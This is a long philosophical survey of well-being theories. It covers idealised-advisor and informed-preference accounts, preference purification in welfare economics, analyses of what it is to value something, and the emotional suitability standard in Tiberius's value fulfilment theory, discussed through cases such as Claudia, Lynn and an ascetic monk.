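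Railton hoped to bring the two selves closer by asking what the advisor would want for the actual person. Shemmer points out that people can want things for others without having their good in mind. For example, John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but for John's own sake. If an advisor wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of perversely wanting his actual self to suffer. The theorist cannot rule this out by stipulating that the advisor is benevolent, because a benevolent person aims at someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is meant to explain.

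Even a well-meaning advisor may judge badly. Sobel imagines one who has known such splendid lives that she sees the actual person's life as people might see their own after severe brain damage, and thinks the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suggests, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, that she would react this way only if she saw the ordinary life as a loss compared with her own, and that a sound procedure would have her evaluate outcomes instead of gains and losses. This seems right, but the improvement comes from giving her a rule for evaluating lives, since she already had all the information.

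Suppose a man's informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to convert just because his informed self wants him to. This leads Shemmer to a different kind of rule, that an advisor should give only advice whose justification the man, or at least someone he has good reason to trust, could see. Shemmer considers any other advice an imposition.

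Tubert is more optimistic in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, which defends an advisor model of reasons for action. Tubert argues that the model is closely tied to the actual agent's psychology because the advisor is a more rational version of that agent. This is most convincing when the improvements are small, as when Lonnie is told that he is dehydrated and little else about him changes.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, starts from cases in which learning one fact improves a person's desires. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged would lose that desire if he found out that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. In such cases, people seem to get closer to what is good for them by learning more, which Loeb treats as an epistemological intuition. A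 second, motivational intuition is that a person's good has to be connected with what moves her. Full-information theories try to satisfy both intuitions, but Loeb argues that no single theory can. The more the idealised advisor knows, the better she satisfies the epistemological intuition, but the less she resembles the actual person. Loeb finds it hard to see why the motives of such a different being should matter to the actual person's good, even when they are motives on her behalf.

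Requiring only moderate information is a compromise with its own difficulties, although Fumagalli holds that these criticisms apply to ideal preferences and not to informed ones. Loeb objected, in a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, that limiting the information to what science had discovered in the person's lifetime makes what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lived. A smoker in 1900 could not have learned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so under this limit smoking was good for her if she would still have wanted it after reading everything available then. Fumagalli can avoid this result if accurate information about cigarettes includes the risk of cancer, even if no one had discovered it yet.

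But the question of authority can arise over even a very modest idealisation. Norlin's tactless friend lacks one ordinary piece of information, how his remarks feel to the people who hear them, and he couldn't take it in without becoming a different sort of person. Whether learning something would change what a person cares about matters more here than how much she has to learn.

Tiberius (1997), in *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation*, turns from the advisor to the person who has to decide. She asks what standards govern good deliberation when people consider what would be best for them, as in choosing a college, thinking about marriage, or deciding whether to take in parents who need care. Full information is a poor answer. A daughter deciding whether her father should move in can't obtain it, and the ideal gives no guidance on which facts to look for or how to weigh them. She might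 reasonably stop once she knows what care he needs and what she would have to give up. Whether that is enough depends on what matters to her as well as how much she has left to learn.

Any account, whether of preferences or values, faces the problem of authority if it lets an improved version of a person determine what is good for her. An account could avoid the problem by using only standards that the actual person already accepts. The tactless man might then have no reason to change. That would be bad for his friends, but it is an objection to a theory of *his* well-being only if his tactlessness is also bad for him, and anyone who thinks it is has to explain why.

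### Are there true preferences under the mistakes?

Welfare economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and count people as better off the more they satisfy those preferences. This requires the choices to be consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which people chose inconsistently. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at which of the same prices they would sell it. Both groups had the same options, to leave with a mug or with money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers, perhaps because losing a mug feels worse than gaining one feels good. Having just received a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more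 than twice as much, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Behavioural welfare economists tend to treat such inconsistencies as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. Sunstein and Thaler, for example, want to make people better off in those people's own judgement, and describe a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

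Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues devised a statistical version for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles with her health, but her answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a psychological model to her answers to estimate how much she distorts probabilities and how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. He then replaces those estimates with the figures for an unbiased person and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

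Infante and colleagues object that all this presupposes an inner rational agent, a faultless reasoner inside each person whose wishes are distorted by that person's psychology. Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but it doesn't follow that he knows how much the enjoyment matters compared with the health. If sound reasoning leaves that open, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error by taking it. So removing all of Joe's mistakes might not reveal a true preference between cake and fruit.

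Some choices are mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less. But we can rank tariffs by price without asking the customers anything, and we have no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

Fumagalli replies that a theory of informed preferences does not need an inner agent, because its information and consistency conditions apply to the preferences themselves, whatever mental process produced them. Beck (2023) similarly argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that purification requires only structural rationality (how a person's attitudes fit together), not procedural rationality (how she reasons).

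Fumagalli's main illustration is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as unambiguously better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice varies with something irrelevant, such as the layout of a counter, they treat it as indeterminate which option is better, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood what is on offer. Joe's choices would leave cake and fruit unranked. But if he never took celery when he could have had cake, cake would count as better for him than celery. When someone puts different prices on the same thing in different settings, economists can at least work out a highest and a lowest price. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them, which suggests that many people accept consistency as a standard for their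 choices.

This is a good answer to the charge that informed preferences require an inner agent, but the method gives no verdict in many of the cases where people most need one. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why these gaps may be permanent. A tenant is choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one with a long commute and woods nearby. She prefers the small flat after a bad journey to work, and the large one when the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. Thoma grants that she ought to settle on one stable preference, since otherwise she might keep paying to switch. But it doesn't follow that there is one particular preference she ought to settle on. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for the inference that there is, and that an economist could therefore measure her welfare precisely.

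Economists who make this error may end up relying on their own values. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, and that methods like Bleichrodt's impose risk neutrality. If the unconscious patient is cautious, the doctor may choose a more dangerous treatment than she would have wanted, believing that he is only correcting her errors. There can be good reasons to favour health or risk neutrality, but the person may not share them.

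Fumagalli also has to explain why satisfying informed preferences should *constitute* a person's welfare, since Hausman accepts only that preferences are often good evidence of it. Fumagalli answers partly that well-informed and consistent preferences tend to serve people better, because misinformed people often fail to achieve their own goals and people with circular preferences are vulnerable to sure losses. Both claims are plausible, but both depend on how well preferences serve goals the person already has. That makes the goals look more basic than the preferences, and raises the question of which goals should be the standard for judging her preferences.

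A person's values are natural candidates, but speaking of her true values can repeat the economists' mistake. The surgeon who has to choose between working at a hospital abroad and being with her father in his last years may never have settled how much each matters to her. She can settle it now for good reasons. But if a counsellor tells her that deep down she has always put her father first, he may be making the decision for her.

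## What valuing is and how it differs from preferring

Even if the surgeon has no settled preference between her work and her father, she clearly values both. To prefer something is to rank it above something else, which people can do without caring much about either. A passenger who prefers aisle seats to window seats wouldn't mind waking up with the opposite preference. The surgeon would be horrified to wake up indifferent to her father, even though her choice would then be much easier.

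Philosophers disagree about what valuing is, a question Lewis separates from that of which conditions are ideal for valuing. Anyone who hopes to improve people's values must first say what valuing is, because some accounts of it leave little to improve. Four cases help to compare these accounts. A smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, and an irritated diner wants the waiter to bring the ketchup. Neither of them values what they want. A mother, by contrast, values being a parent. Finally, a man judges opera worthwhile but has never felt any inclination to listen to it. His case is harder to classify, though few people would say that he values opera.

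### Wanting to want something

Before Lewis equated valuing with desiring to desire, Harry Frankfurt used a similar idea to explain free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may think carefully about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving. The unwilling smoker resembles the first addict, and her wish to be rid of her craving seems to explain why smoking isn't one of her values.

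However, people can want to have a desire without valuing its object. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, recalls Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about what it is like to crave heroin. He wants to want heroin, but he doesn't value it. The man who thinks well of opera raises a similar problem if he wishes he enjoyed it. On Lewis's account he already values opera, but it seems truer to say he would like to value it.

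One reply uses Frankfurt's notion of a volition. The curious man wants to feel the craving but doesn't want it to move him to take the drug. The other man can't want his desire for opera to move him, because he has no such desire yet. So neither has the relevant volition, and the revised account is right about both.

Watson's main objection, that a second-order volition is just another desire, is harder to answer. It resembles Smith's objection to Lewis. Suppose the smoker wants to lose her craving only because her colleagues look down on smokers, and she would prefer not to care what they think. It isn't obvious that her wish to lose the craving represents her any better than the craving does. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, which leaves no further question about whether she wants to want it. Watson finds this arbitrary because it seems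 to amount to refusing to keep asking.

Frankfurt also allows that people may form their volitions capriciously, and says that these express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". If he is right, valuing something is just having a preference about one's own desires. It is hard to see why preferences about desires should have to meet standards that preferences about seats do not.

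The account also seems to mistake what people think about when they decide what to do. When the mother plans a Saturday with her daughter, she thinks about what would be good to do together. As Watson points out, people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only later, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on.

### Judging something good

Watson's own account ties a person's values to her judgement. They are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She sees nothing in favour of doing so, not even some small value that her love for the child outweighs. More lasting desires can also conflict with judgement. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil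 from it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson attributes this aversion to her upbringing and does not count it as one of her values.

The account easily handles the smoker and the diner. When he is most irritated, the diner might insist that the ketchup really matters. But Watson notes that a strong desire can influence someone's judgement while it lasts, which is one reason for going by what people judge in cool moments.

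Raibley argues that judging something good is neither necessary nor sufficient for valuing it. Someone can value finishing a marathon, or owning a home near the water, without taking a position on whether it is objectively worthwhile. And a repressed gay man might judge that physical intimacy with women is good but have no desire for it, in which case we wouldn't say he values it.

Watson can answer the second point, because for him valuing also involves wanting. If someone's supposed evaluation never inclined him to act in appropriate circumstances, that would be evidence that he didn't hold it. This gives the expected answer about the man who thinks well of opera, but it does so by adding motivation to the account. It would be wrong to accuse the man of insincerity, since he may honestly think opera is one of the great human achievements.

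In his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A man can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, yet have no inclination to write one. The other man seems to recognise the merits of opera in much the same way.

Some people who are unmoved by what they think good are different from him. Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see all the good to be won and lack the will to pursue it. A keen gardener in a deep depression may still think her garden worth tending but be unable to go outside. Smith regards this as a kind of irrationality, because her depression has interfered with the normal connection between judging something good and wanting it. We would naturally say that she still values her garden,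 at least if the desire returns when she recovers. A missing desire can therefore mean either that a person lacks the value or that something is stopping her from wanting what she values.

A further question is what gives these judgements their authority. Watson's *Free Agency* treats them as representing the person in a way that mere desires do not. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson only moves Frankfurt's regress from desires to values unless people can give persuasive reasons for the values they hold. That seems right, so an account based on judgement has to explain how a person could judge badly.

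### Worthy and unworthy desires

Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self*, also in Watson's anthology, describes two ways of assessing desires. Someone who is hungry but would also like to swim may put off lunch so that he can do both. He postpones eating only because it conflicts with swimming. In what Taylor calls strong evaluation, a person rejects a desire as unworthy, whether or not it conflicts with anything else she wants. For example, she may long to run away from danger but stay because running would be cowardly.

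A person can approach the same temptation in either way. A man who overeats may see his habit as degrading, because he wants to be someone who controls his appetites. He may also come to see it in terms of cholesterol and being too heavy to climb the stairs, and weigh these drawbacks against the pleasure of cake.

Taylor uses the distinction against the view that people create their values by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance. In Sartre's view, no reasons could settle the matter, and the young man simply had to choose. Taylor replies that if choosing gave the two claims their force, the young man could escape his dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer counted. He could also turn whether to get an ice cream into a terrible dilemma. The young man's dilemma is terrible because he finds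 that both claims already matter. For Taylor, strong evaluations are attempts to put into words a sense of what is worthy, and people can get this wrong through self-deception or insensitivity, so they always have a reason to re-examine their evaluations.

This argument is useful to anyone who thinks that values can improve, because a person who simply chose her values could not be wrong about them. As an analysis of valuing, though, strong evaluation would be too narrow. A woman can value ice hockey without thinking it base to want to stay at home. Classing a desire as base can also be a mistake. Watson mentions a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. A contented celibate, by contrast, sees something good in sex but gives it up for something he thinks better. The first man is certainly a strong evaluator, but he may have more need than the celibate to reconsider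 his view of his desires.

### Identifying with an attitude

Scanlon observes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, shifts his attention to which higher-order attitudes people identify with wholeheartedly. Raibley builds an analysis of valuing on this idea and on work by Michael Bratman. On this analysis, to value something is to have a favourable attitude to it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and to identify stably with that attitude. Someone identifies with an attitude if it doesn't feel alien to her, she approves of it without inner conflict, and she takes it to justify what she does. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, adds that she must be adequately informed about the thing, and that her attitude must shape her emotions and deliberation.

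This analysis handles all four cases. The smoker has the desire but disowns it, the diner will have forgotten his by the end of the meal, and the man who admires opera has no favourable attitude to identify with beyond a bare opinion. The mother loves her daughter and identifies with that love. She may feel only exhaustion at three in the morning, but Raibley allows stable identification to weaken or even vanish for a time.

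The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offers a harder case. Christine Korsgaard had described seeing a piece of cake in the fridge, stepping back from the desire to eat it, deciding that it wasn't worth the calories, and walking away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly points out that a woman with severe anorexia might describe her own thoughts in the same words. The woman identifies with her desire to be thin and regards her hunger as foreign to her, but to her friends it looks as though the illness is controlling her.

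Raibley accepts that this woman may really value being thin, and even that she gains something each time she acts on that value. But he replies that her life as a whole can't be going especially well, because by destroying her health she is destroying her ability to pursue her career, look after the people she loves and do whatever else she values. He is right to separate what she values from what is good for her, even if some will think he still concedes too much by allowing that going hungry does her any good at all. A person can wholeheartedly value something that it would be better for her not to value, and if this were impossible there would be much less reason to try to improve anyone's values.

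### A pattern of feeling, wanting and judging

According to Tiberius's *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, to value something is to have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward it, and to take it to be relevant to how one's life goes. In her example, a person who values being a parent plans to spend time with her child, enjoys that time, and feels disappointed if she misses the child's ballet recital. When she wonders how well her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent. On Samuel Scheffler's similar account, someone who values a thing also believes that it is valuable, sees her emotions about it as fitting, and treats it as giving her reasons to act.

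Watson's example of the aversion to divorce is a difficult case here. Suppose the woman feels guilty at the thought of leaving her husband, works hard to preserve the marriage and judges how her life is going by its condition, although she can no longer think of anything in its favour. She shows most of the pattern of valuing. Watson would say that she doesn't value her marriage, but it would be strange to group her with someone who feels nothing about theirs.

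Tiberius can reply that only complete values have every element, and that people's emotions, motives and judgements sometimes conflict. On this view the woman partly values her marriage. This describes her situation better than a yes or no would, and it identifies her difficulty, which is that her judgement has changed but her feelings haven't. It doesn't settle whether she should leave or reconsider her judgement, but a yes or no would hide that question.

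### Reasons, responses and results

As Tiberius argues, it makes sense to ask whether something is appropriate to value, and people tend to think that they should have reasons for valuing what they do. The reasons needn't be elaborate, and "she's my daughter" is usually enough. But nobody needs a reason for liking coriander. If someone asks a woman why she likes it, she can say that she just does. If she gave the same answer when asked why she has spent every weekend for twenty years restoring a chapel, she would seem to be avoiding the question. An allergy may give her good reason not to eat coriander, but liking it isn't a mistake.

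Valuing also involves standards for how to respond to what one values. Tiberius takes this idea from Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that things differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. People should value a friend with affection, loyalty and concern for her own sake, and a good hammer by using it carefully. Someone who rings his friends only when he needs a favour may value having them very highly, but he values them in the way he should value a tool.

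It is easy to confuse the standard for succeeding at a value with the standard for whether to have that value at all. A father who values being a good parent succeeds only if he looks after his daughter well, and he may wrongly believe that he does. If he keeps missing her recitals, he is failing as a parent by his own standards. This gives him a reason to rearrange his schedule, but not to change his values.

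The woman with anorexia shows why the difference matters. Being thin has clear standards of success, and she may meet them better every month. But her success doesn't show that she is right to value thinness so highly, and her life gets worse the more she succeeds. Only standards for having a value can support the claim that her values need to improve.

Anderson's idea could supply a standard for succeeding by a value or a standard for having one. Usually, responding properly is part of succeeding, because one can't be a good friend without some warmth, and Tiberius notes that people fulfil certain values partly by having the right attitudes. But one could also use the idea to argue that some things don't deserve the devotion they receive, such as a celebrity who has never heard of the fan. Applying this standard for having a value would require a view about how much devotion celebrities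 deserve. Tiberius's standards mainly concern whether a value suits the person's emotions, has reasons behind it, lasts, and fits with her other values. This leaves open whether a theorist can apply them without relying on his own values.

Philosophers call a standard constitutive if it applies to an attitude because of the kind of attitude it is. Belief is the usual example. Someone who believes the train leaves at noon has made a mistake if it leaves at eleven, whatever she wants, because beliefs are supposed to be true. If valuing has constitutive standards, anyone who values something is already subject to them, and a critic doesn't have to bring in standards from outside.

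The pattern analysis does not provide such standards by itself. Suppose a woman pursues a career in law and thinks it worthwhile, but never feels anything about it. On the pattern analysis she only partly values her career, but that isn't yet a criticism, just as a puddle isn't a bad lake because it falls short of being one. The shortfall matters because she plans her life around her career and judges her life by it, so she is relying on an attitude that she only partly has. This argument also assumes that people want their values to guide them over time. That seems true of nearly everyone who has values, but it is a claim about people and not part of the meaning of "value".

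### How sharp is the difference?

One serious doubt about the distinction is that valuing and liking may differ only in degree. Raibley says that valuing comes in degrees, and his examples include tasting fine wines alongside honesty and freedom. A man might enjoy wine with dinner, then join a tasting club, then plan all his holidays around vineyards, with no particular day on which his liking became a value.

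A defender can accept this, since many real differences have blurred edges, and the demand for reasons grows as the man stakes more on wine. "I like it" is reason enough to open a second bottle but not to sell the family home and buy a vineyard. However, a theory on which only values count towards well-being then has to explain why small likings don't count at all. In Raibley's own example, someone walking through a market suddenly wants an apple, then buys and eats one, which surely does him some small good. Raibley later revised his theory so that satisfying a passing desire benefits a person slightly, as long as it doesn't clash with what he values.

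Preferences may depend on reasons too. A tenant who prefers one flat for its light will change her mind when she learns that a tower block is about to go up next door. Even simple desires may involve some kind of evaluation. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* defends the old idea that to desire something is to be in a state in which it seems good. On this view, Watson was wrong to hold that desires involve no evaluation of what is good.

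But how something seems to a person can differ from what she judges it to be. In a familiar illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length, and nobody thinks her unreasonable for that. In the same way, the cigarette may still seem good to the unwilling smoker.

The tenant's preference is a better example for the critic because it plainly depends on reasons. But those reasons may themselves depend on her values. Smith borrows a case from Philippa Foot in which a man who wants to go home should catch the noon train, but the advice no longer applies once he stops wanting to go home. Similarly, if the tenant wants light because she paints, she may lose her reason for preferring that flat if she gives up painting. The question of whether painting deserves such a large place in her life is different, because it isn't about how to get something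 else.

This doesn't work for every preference, and some preferences for things in themselves may also be open to criticism. The case for improving values can still hold, because it requires only that there are standards for judging values, and there could be standards for judging preferences too. But defenders of idealised preferences could then adopt the same standards, and the two approaches would be more similar than their supporters suggest.

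The last difficulty is that life can go well or badly for creatures that have no values. Frankfurt classed all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and Watson thought that animals make no evaluations. Yet a baby with earache is badly off, and so is a dog with a broken leg. Raibley suggests in a note that a child's well-being depends on how well equipped she is to become a flourishing adult. It can't depend only on this, because an earache that leaves no lasting damage is still bad for the baby, and a child who will die at five also has good and bad days.

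Comfort and enjoyment are good for a baby long before she values anything, and it would be odd if they stopped being good for her once she began to. This is a problem for a theorist who replies that value fulfilment is what is good for a person, but only once she has values. If comfort and enjoyment are still good for her as an adult, she may succeed at everything she values and still lack something that is good for her, most obviously when the life she values makes her miserable.

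## Emotional suitability: whether a value fits the person's feelings

The philosopher Daniel Haybron imagines Claudia, an attorney who wants wealth and social status more than happiness. She has won both at a prestigious firm, where the work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, and would find either worthwhile, but she wouldn't accept an average income for any amount of happiness. Haybron stipulates that she isn't ignorant or thoughtless and has made no error of reasoning. A theorist who corrects people's preferences only for such faults would leave hers unchanged but, as Raibley observes, Claudia doesn't seem to be doing especially well.

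A different criticism comes from value fulfilment theory, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils her appropriate values over time. According to *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, these values must suit her emotions, be possible to fulfil together, and be ones she sees as making her life go well. Emotional suitability is the fit between a value and the person's lasting emotional dispositions. If a teacher dreads school every September for ten years, teaching probably doesn't suit her, but dreading it in the last week of term isn't enough to show that.

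A suitable value needn't always feel pleasant. In an example from the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, someone who values her marriage feels good when it is going well and sad when something threatens it. Her sadness is as much a sign of fit as her pleasure. This complicates Claudia's case, because she is presumably delighted by a promotion and mortified when a rival gets one. Her feelings about status match the value she places on it, but the daily work wears her down. Raibley likewise holds that Claudia really does care about wealth and status, but that being a lawyer is ill-suited to her emotional nature.

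### Does the value have to deserve the feeling?

Philosophers also speak of an emotion fitting its object. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and well-being*, imagines an evil demon who will torture us unless we admire him. Admiring him would be useful but not fitting, because he doesn't merit it. Contempt would be fitting even though it would get us tortured. In this sense, whether an emotion fits depends on what its object is like, not on the temperament of the person who feels it.

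Suppose a woman spends most of her time counting blades of grass. Counting absorbs her, a finished tally delights her and a mown lawn upsets her. Her value suits her feelings about as well as any value could. Someone who still calls it unsuitable must mean that grass doesn't deserve such devotion, and will then have to say what does. Value fulfilment theory needs suitability to mean fit with the person because it is supposed to criticise people's values only from within, and a ranking of deserving objects would come from the theorist. As a reviewer of Tiberius's 2018 book on the theory points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this implies that under certain conditions the grass-counter's life could go well for her.

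Other philosophers are willing to say what deserves our feelings. According to the *Review of Badhwar, Well-Being* (2017), Neera Badhwar takes high well-being to be deep emotional fulfilment in an objectively worthwhile life, which requires moral and intellectual virtue. Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet hold that well-being consists only of happiness that fits its objects. Hooker thinks this is too strict, because joy that rests on a false belief can still make someone's life better while it lasts. If Hooker is right, requiring feelings to fit their objects would rule out too much, even for theorists who are willing to say what deserves joy.

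Hooker also notes that people often want their emotions to fit. His character Archibald longs for others to envy him, but he also wants his strongest desires to be for things that are good whether or not anyone desires them. If he comes to doubt that being envied is good in this way, he has a problem by his own standards. But his doubt is about his reasons for wanting to be envied, and he could have that doubt even if being envied thrilled him.

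### Falling asleep over the classics

People can be wrong for years about what they feel. Tiberius, in *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, mentions someone who identifies as a reader of great literature and so finds it hard to recognise that classic novels put him to sleep. She advises looking for patterns in one's reactions without judging them, and listening to trusted friends, who may notice what one resists admitting. The person in her example should also rule out other explanations. He may just be tired if thrillers put him to sleep too, but if they keep him up late into the night, the classics are probably the cause.

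He could then revise his judgement that reading classics is an important part of his life, reinterpret what it means to value literature, or try to retrain his feelings. The standard of suitability gives him no basis for choosing among these, since each would make the value and his feelings fit each other.

Retraining makes sense when the feeling probably comes from inexperience or something else he can change. Many people are bored by opera until they learn to follow it, and a good course on the nineteenth-century novel might help him in the same way. It helps if he can already enjoy some part of what he is trying to love, and he should decide in advance how long to keep trying. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that people's values, standards and emotional tendencies adjust to one another, for good or bad depending on the details. So even if he manages to change a feeling, that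 doesn't show that changing it was a good idea.

If he responds warmly to much of what he values but not to one way of pursuing it, he would do better to reinterpret the value. He might, for example, love Dickens on the stage. Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that a musician who can no longer play at a high level might do well to shift her standards, for instance towards appreciating other people's performances. She thinks people are unlikely to change the basic things that matter to them, but can adapt how those things matter. Claudia could keep her ambition and look for prominence in work she can bear. But a reinterpretation has to preserve some of what the person cared about. If the reader decides that owning handsome editions is enough, he has given up valuing literature, even if he still uses the word.

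When fair attempts at both have failed, or when people can't change the feeling, it is reasonable to revise the judgement. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because the reader can still think that *Middlemarch* is a great novel and give up only the idea that reading it makes his own life better.

Some values are worth keeping even when they fit the person's feelings poorly. A man who nurses his dying father may find no satisfaction in it and still not want to stop. On value fulfilment theory he may be giving up some well-being, but he isn't necessarily making a mistake, because other things can matter more to him than his own well-being.

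### Goals that suit a temperament

The psychologist Colin DeYoung and Tiberius gave this standard a psychological basis in *Value fulfillment from a cybernetic perspective* (2022). DeYoung (2014) defines cybernetics as the study of goal-directed, self-regulating systems. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. People are much more complicated because they have many goals at once and can revise them.

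In *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, DeYoung distinguishes personality traits from characteristic adaptations. Traits reflect how strongly evolved mechanisms, such as those that respond to threat, operate in a person. Characteristic adaptations are the goals, interpretations and strategies that a person develops for their own circumstances. Suppose Claudia has always been quick to feel threatened. That tendency is a trait, while her aim of becoming a partner, her belief that anything less is failure and her eighty-hour weeks are adaptations. Traits usually change slowly, so if the two clash, it is generally easier to change the adaptations. This is a practical reason to adjust values to feelings more often than feelings to values.

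In a summary in *Books & Papers*, Tiberius defines well-being as the effective pursuit of a set of non-conflicting values that suit the person emotionally, motivationally and cognitively. Earlier cases show why the definition has so many parts. The man who admires opera has a value that suits him cognitively at most, while the unwilling smoker has only the motivation. Someone whose feelings, motives and judgement all favour teaching, but who cannot find a teaching job, has a suitable value that she cannot pursue effectively.

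DeYoung and Tiberius say their theory differs from other psychological theories mainly in giving no list of intrinsic goods, since each person may have her own. Their psychology thus describes how a person pursues her values well, whatever they are. It can't show by itself that doing so is good for her, because a thermostat also regulates itself effectively and nothing is good for a thermostat. That conclusion depends on the philosophical claim that what matters to a person determines what is good for her.

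Fabian (2022), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, adds several theories about the self to explain how people identify, refine and affirm appropriate values. One is self-discrepancy theory, which compares who someone is with who she would like to be and who she thinks she ought to be. E. Tory Higgins, who developed the theory, linked falling short of the ideal with dejection and falling short of the "ought" with anxiety, though studies don't always find this difference. A reader who feels guilty about his unread classics but never disappointed at missing them may be trying to satisfy someone else's idea of an educated man.

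Fabian also draws on self-verification theory, which says that people look for confirmation of how they already see themselves. That would explain why the reader is slow to notice his own boredom. Fabian also uses research on contingencies of self-worth, the things a person's self-esteem depends on. Claudia's pleasure at a promotion may be mostly relief that she is still worth something. These additions make the standard harder to apply but more accurate, because they suggest that feeling good about a success is weaker evidence of fit than it seems.

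Fabian also includes self-determination theory, which is harder to reconcile with value fulfilment. It holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships, which looks very much like a list of things that are good for everyone. A defender of value fulfilment can treat these needs as facts about which values tend to suit human beings. A hermit who flourished without close relationships would then be unusual, but he wouldn't be missing anything that is good for everyone.

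### Lynn's relief

The repressed gay man who feels no desire for women doesn't value intimacy with them, but Arpaly's example of Lynn is harder. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is horrified. She regards her attraction to women as foreign to her, and nothing frightens her more than the thought of acting on it. Suppose she judges that a good life for her means marrying a man, and she marries one and stays married. On Raibley's analysis of valuing, she values avoiding relationships with women and succeeds in avoiding them.

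Raibley, using a distinction of Higgins's, calls this a prevention value. Succeeding at it brings Lynn relief or a sense of security but never joy, and she feels that something is missing. If this is true of her whole romantic life, her values fit her feelings badly. She can't reasonably hope to retrain her attraction, since attempts to change people's sexual orientation have a long record of failure and harm. So her judgement has to change, unless she gives up on fit. Raibley adds that if her main fear is what her friends and family will think, she is also overlooking the many people who would accept her. Someone like Joe, whose church rejects his sexuality, may also lose a community he loves.

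This verdict on Lynn doesn't rely on a view about which relationships are better. A straight woman with the same husband and beliefs about marriage might have a value that suits her perfectly.

It is less clear what makes the misfit bad. Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias suggest that activities and goals that don't suit someone's emotional nature are not fully her values, because she is unlikely to go on identifying with them. Raibley replies that Lynn's values may be stable. She might keep up her marriage for forty years, and it seems wrong to say that her life goes well as long as her resolve holds. In Raibley's view, the conflict between her values and the feelings she can't easily change harms her directly, even if it never disrupts her plans.

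### The ascetic who succeeds

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Tiberius's theory ambiguous about why emotional suitability matters. Tiberius writes that our feelings can teach us things about our well-being that we didn't know, which treats them as evidence of what we value. She also writes that we are better at meeting our aims when our emotions, desires and judgements agree, which treats them as a means to fulfilling our values. Sometimes she seems to treat emotional fulfilment as good in itself.

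The reviewer's test case is a strong-willed ascetic, such as a monk who fasts, sleeps little and keeps silent because he judges that this is how to live. He longs for company and good food, but in thirty years he has never given in.

Suppose a man has kept ascetic vows for thirty years but still longs for company. If feelings are evidence of what he values, his longing suggests that he values the ascetic life less than he thinks. Tiberius could answer that all his feelings count, including any peace or pride he takes in his discipline, and that they may show he values both solitude and company. But if he feels only longing, it is odd to tell him that he never really valued his vows. He may have valued them all along and been unable to bring his feelings into line with them.

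If feelings are only a means, his life is going well, because he has managed without them. A defender can accept this and reply that he is unusual. Most people who fight their feelings every day eventually lose, or have little energy left for anything else, so it would still make sense to look for values that fit. However, the reviewer expects some readers to find the verdict that his life is going well jarring, and the same verdict would apply to Lynn if she were equally strong.

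Treating emotional fulfilment as good in itself explains why the monk's life is worse than it might have been. But then fulfilment is good for him whether or not he values it, so the theorist has moved towards an objective-list theory after all.

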